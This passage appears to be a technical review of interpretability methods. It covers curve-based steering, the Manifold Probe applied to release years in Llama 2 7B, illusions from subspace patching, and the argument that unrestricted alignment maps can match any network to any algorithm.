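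The method also worked on a network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Steering along the curve produced a smoothly moving car, while steering along the straight path produced a blurred car that then jumped to its destination. The car's position varies along a line, but the fitted curve was closed because the network represented the wall at one end and the goal at the other similarly. A curve can therefore steer the network well even when its shape differs from that of the quantity it represents.

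### A curve with no shape chosen in advance

The Manifold Probe, from *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, needs no list of candidate shapes. An ordinary probe predicts a fixed target, such as the release year of a song. The Manifold Probe also chooses the target. It searches for a smooth function f of the year z, together with weights w and a constant b, so that wᵀx + b predicts f(z) from the activation x as accurately as possible. It then finds further functions that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Regressing the activations on these functions gives a direction uₖ for each, and the fitted curve is

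φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … .

The functions must have a variance of 1, since otherwise f = 0 would give a perfect prediction. Penalties on sharp bends and large weights limit overfitting, and the R² on test data shows which functions the activations contain. In Llama 2 7B, the most predictable function of the release date was almost the date itself. After rotation, the first five functions roughly separated the decades, with test R² values between 0.34 and 0.44.

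The method assumes that the rest of an activation's content is independent of the concept. Release dates may violate this assumption, because the mix of songs, films and books and the language of their titles could differ between decades. The fitted curve would then partly describe those differences.

To test whether the model uses the curve, the study took 1,400 works and, for every target year from 1950 to 2020, added 100 times φ(z), the displacement the fit assigns to that year, to the activation on the last token of the title. Steering at layers up to about 15 made the model more likely to complete the prompt with a year within two years of the target than without steering, so the fitted directions influence the answer. By layer 20 the effect had disappeared. The study compared steered runs only with unsteered ones, and not with steering along a straight line for the year or along random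 directions. The factor of 100 also pushes the activation far beyond the displacement the fit assigns to any year, so the experiment does not test movement along the curve at its actual scale.

### Flexible interventions

An intervention can mislead in the same way as a probe if researchers search for the subspace with the largest effect. Makelov and colleagues described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). Suppose, for example, that an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for Monday and −1 for Friday, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for every normal input, but a positive value would make later layers output "Monday".

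The Friday activation is (−1, 0) and the Monday activation is (1, 0). Replacing either coordinate of the Friday activation with its Monday value has no effect, because later layers ignore the first coordinate and the second is 0 in both activations. Now we patch along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). The activations differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding it to the Friday activation gives (0, 1), and the model answers "Monday". The patch has used the difference in the ignored coordinate to change the second one, which activates a dormant pathway. The result misleadingly suggests that the diagonal stores the weekday. Makelov and colleagues found such cases in factual recall and in a task where a model picks the right name to complete a sentence.

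Random subspaces rarely combine an ignored direction with a dormant one in the right way, so they do not reveal the problem. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their control, but their method of choosing directions offers some protection. They build the basis from the differences between centroids, so at least some centroids differ along every direction in it. In the example, the basis would contain only the first coordinate, and patching it would have no effect. The risk is greatest when an optimiser selects the direction by its effect on the output.

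Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad. Nearly any useful direction can be split into a part that later layers ignore and a part they read, so even a sound explanation may count as an illusion. They attributed the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. Whichever side is right, researchers can still patch the two parts separately and test whether the part that later layers read also varies on normal inputs.

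Flexibility causes a more general problem when researchers match a network to an entire algorithm. They fit an alignment map, which transforms the activations so that each group of new coordinates represents one variable of the algorithm. They then swap one variable's coordinates between two inputs, convert the result back into an activation, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. Most studies restrict the map to a rotation or another linear function.

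In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues removed this restriction and proved that, if any invertible map is allowed, some map will match any given network to any given algorithm. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs keep different activations and that the later layers can produce every required output from some activation. The map can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from its activation, assigns the values the algorithm needs, and sends each swapped combination to an activation that gives the right output. In an experiment with randomly initialised language models, which could not do the task, such maps still predicted the effect of every swap correctly.

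Researchers can avoid this result by allowing only linear maps, but the conclusion then depends on the assumption that the network encodes its variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. Testing on new combinations of inputs makes a lookup table less likely to succeed, and fitting the same map to an untrained network measures how much of the match comes from the map. For a fitted weekday curve, the equivalent control is to steer along an equally flexible curve that passes through the days in scrambled order, and to compare how natural the outputs remain between days on the two curves.
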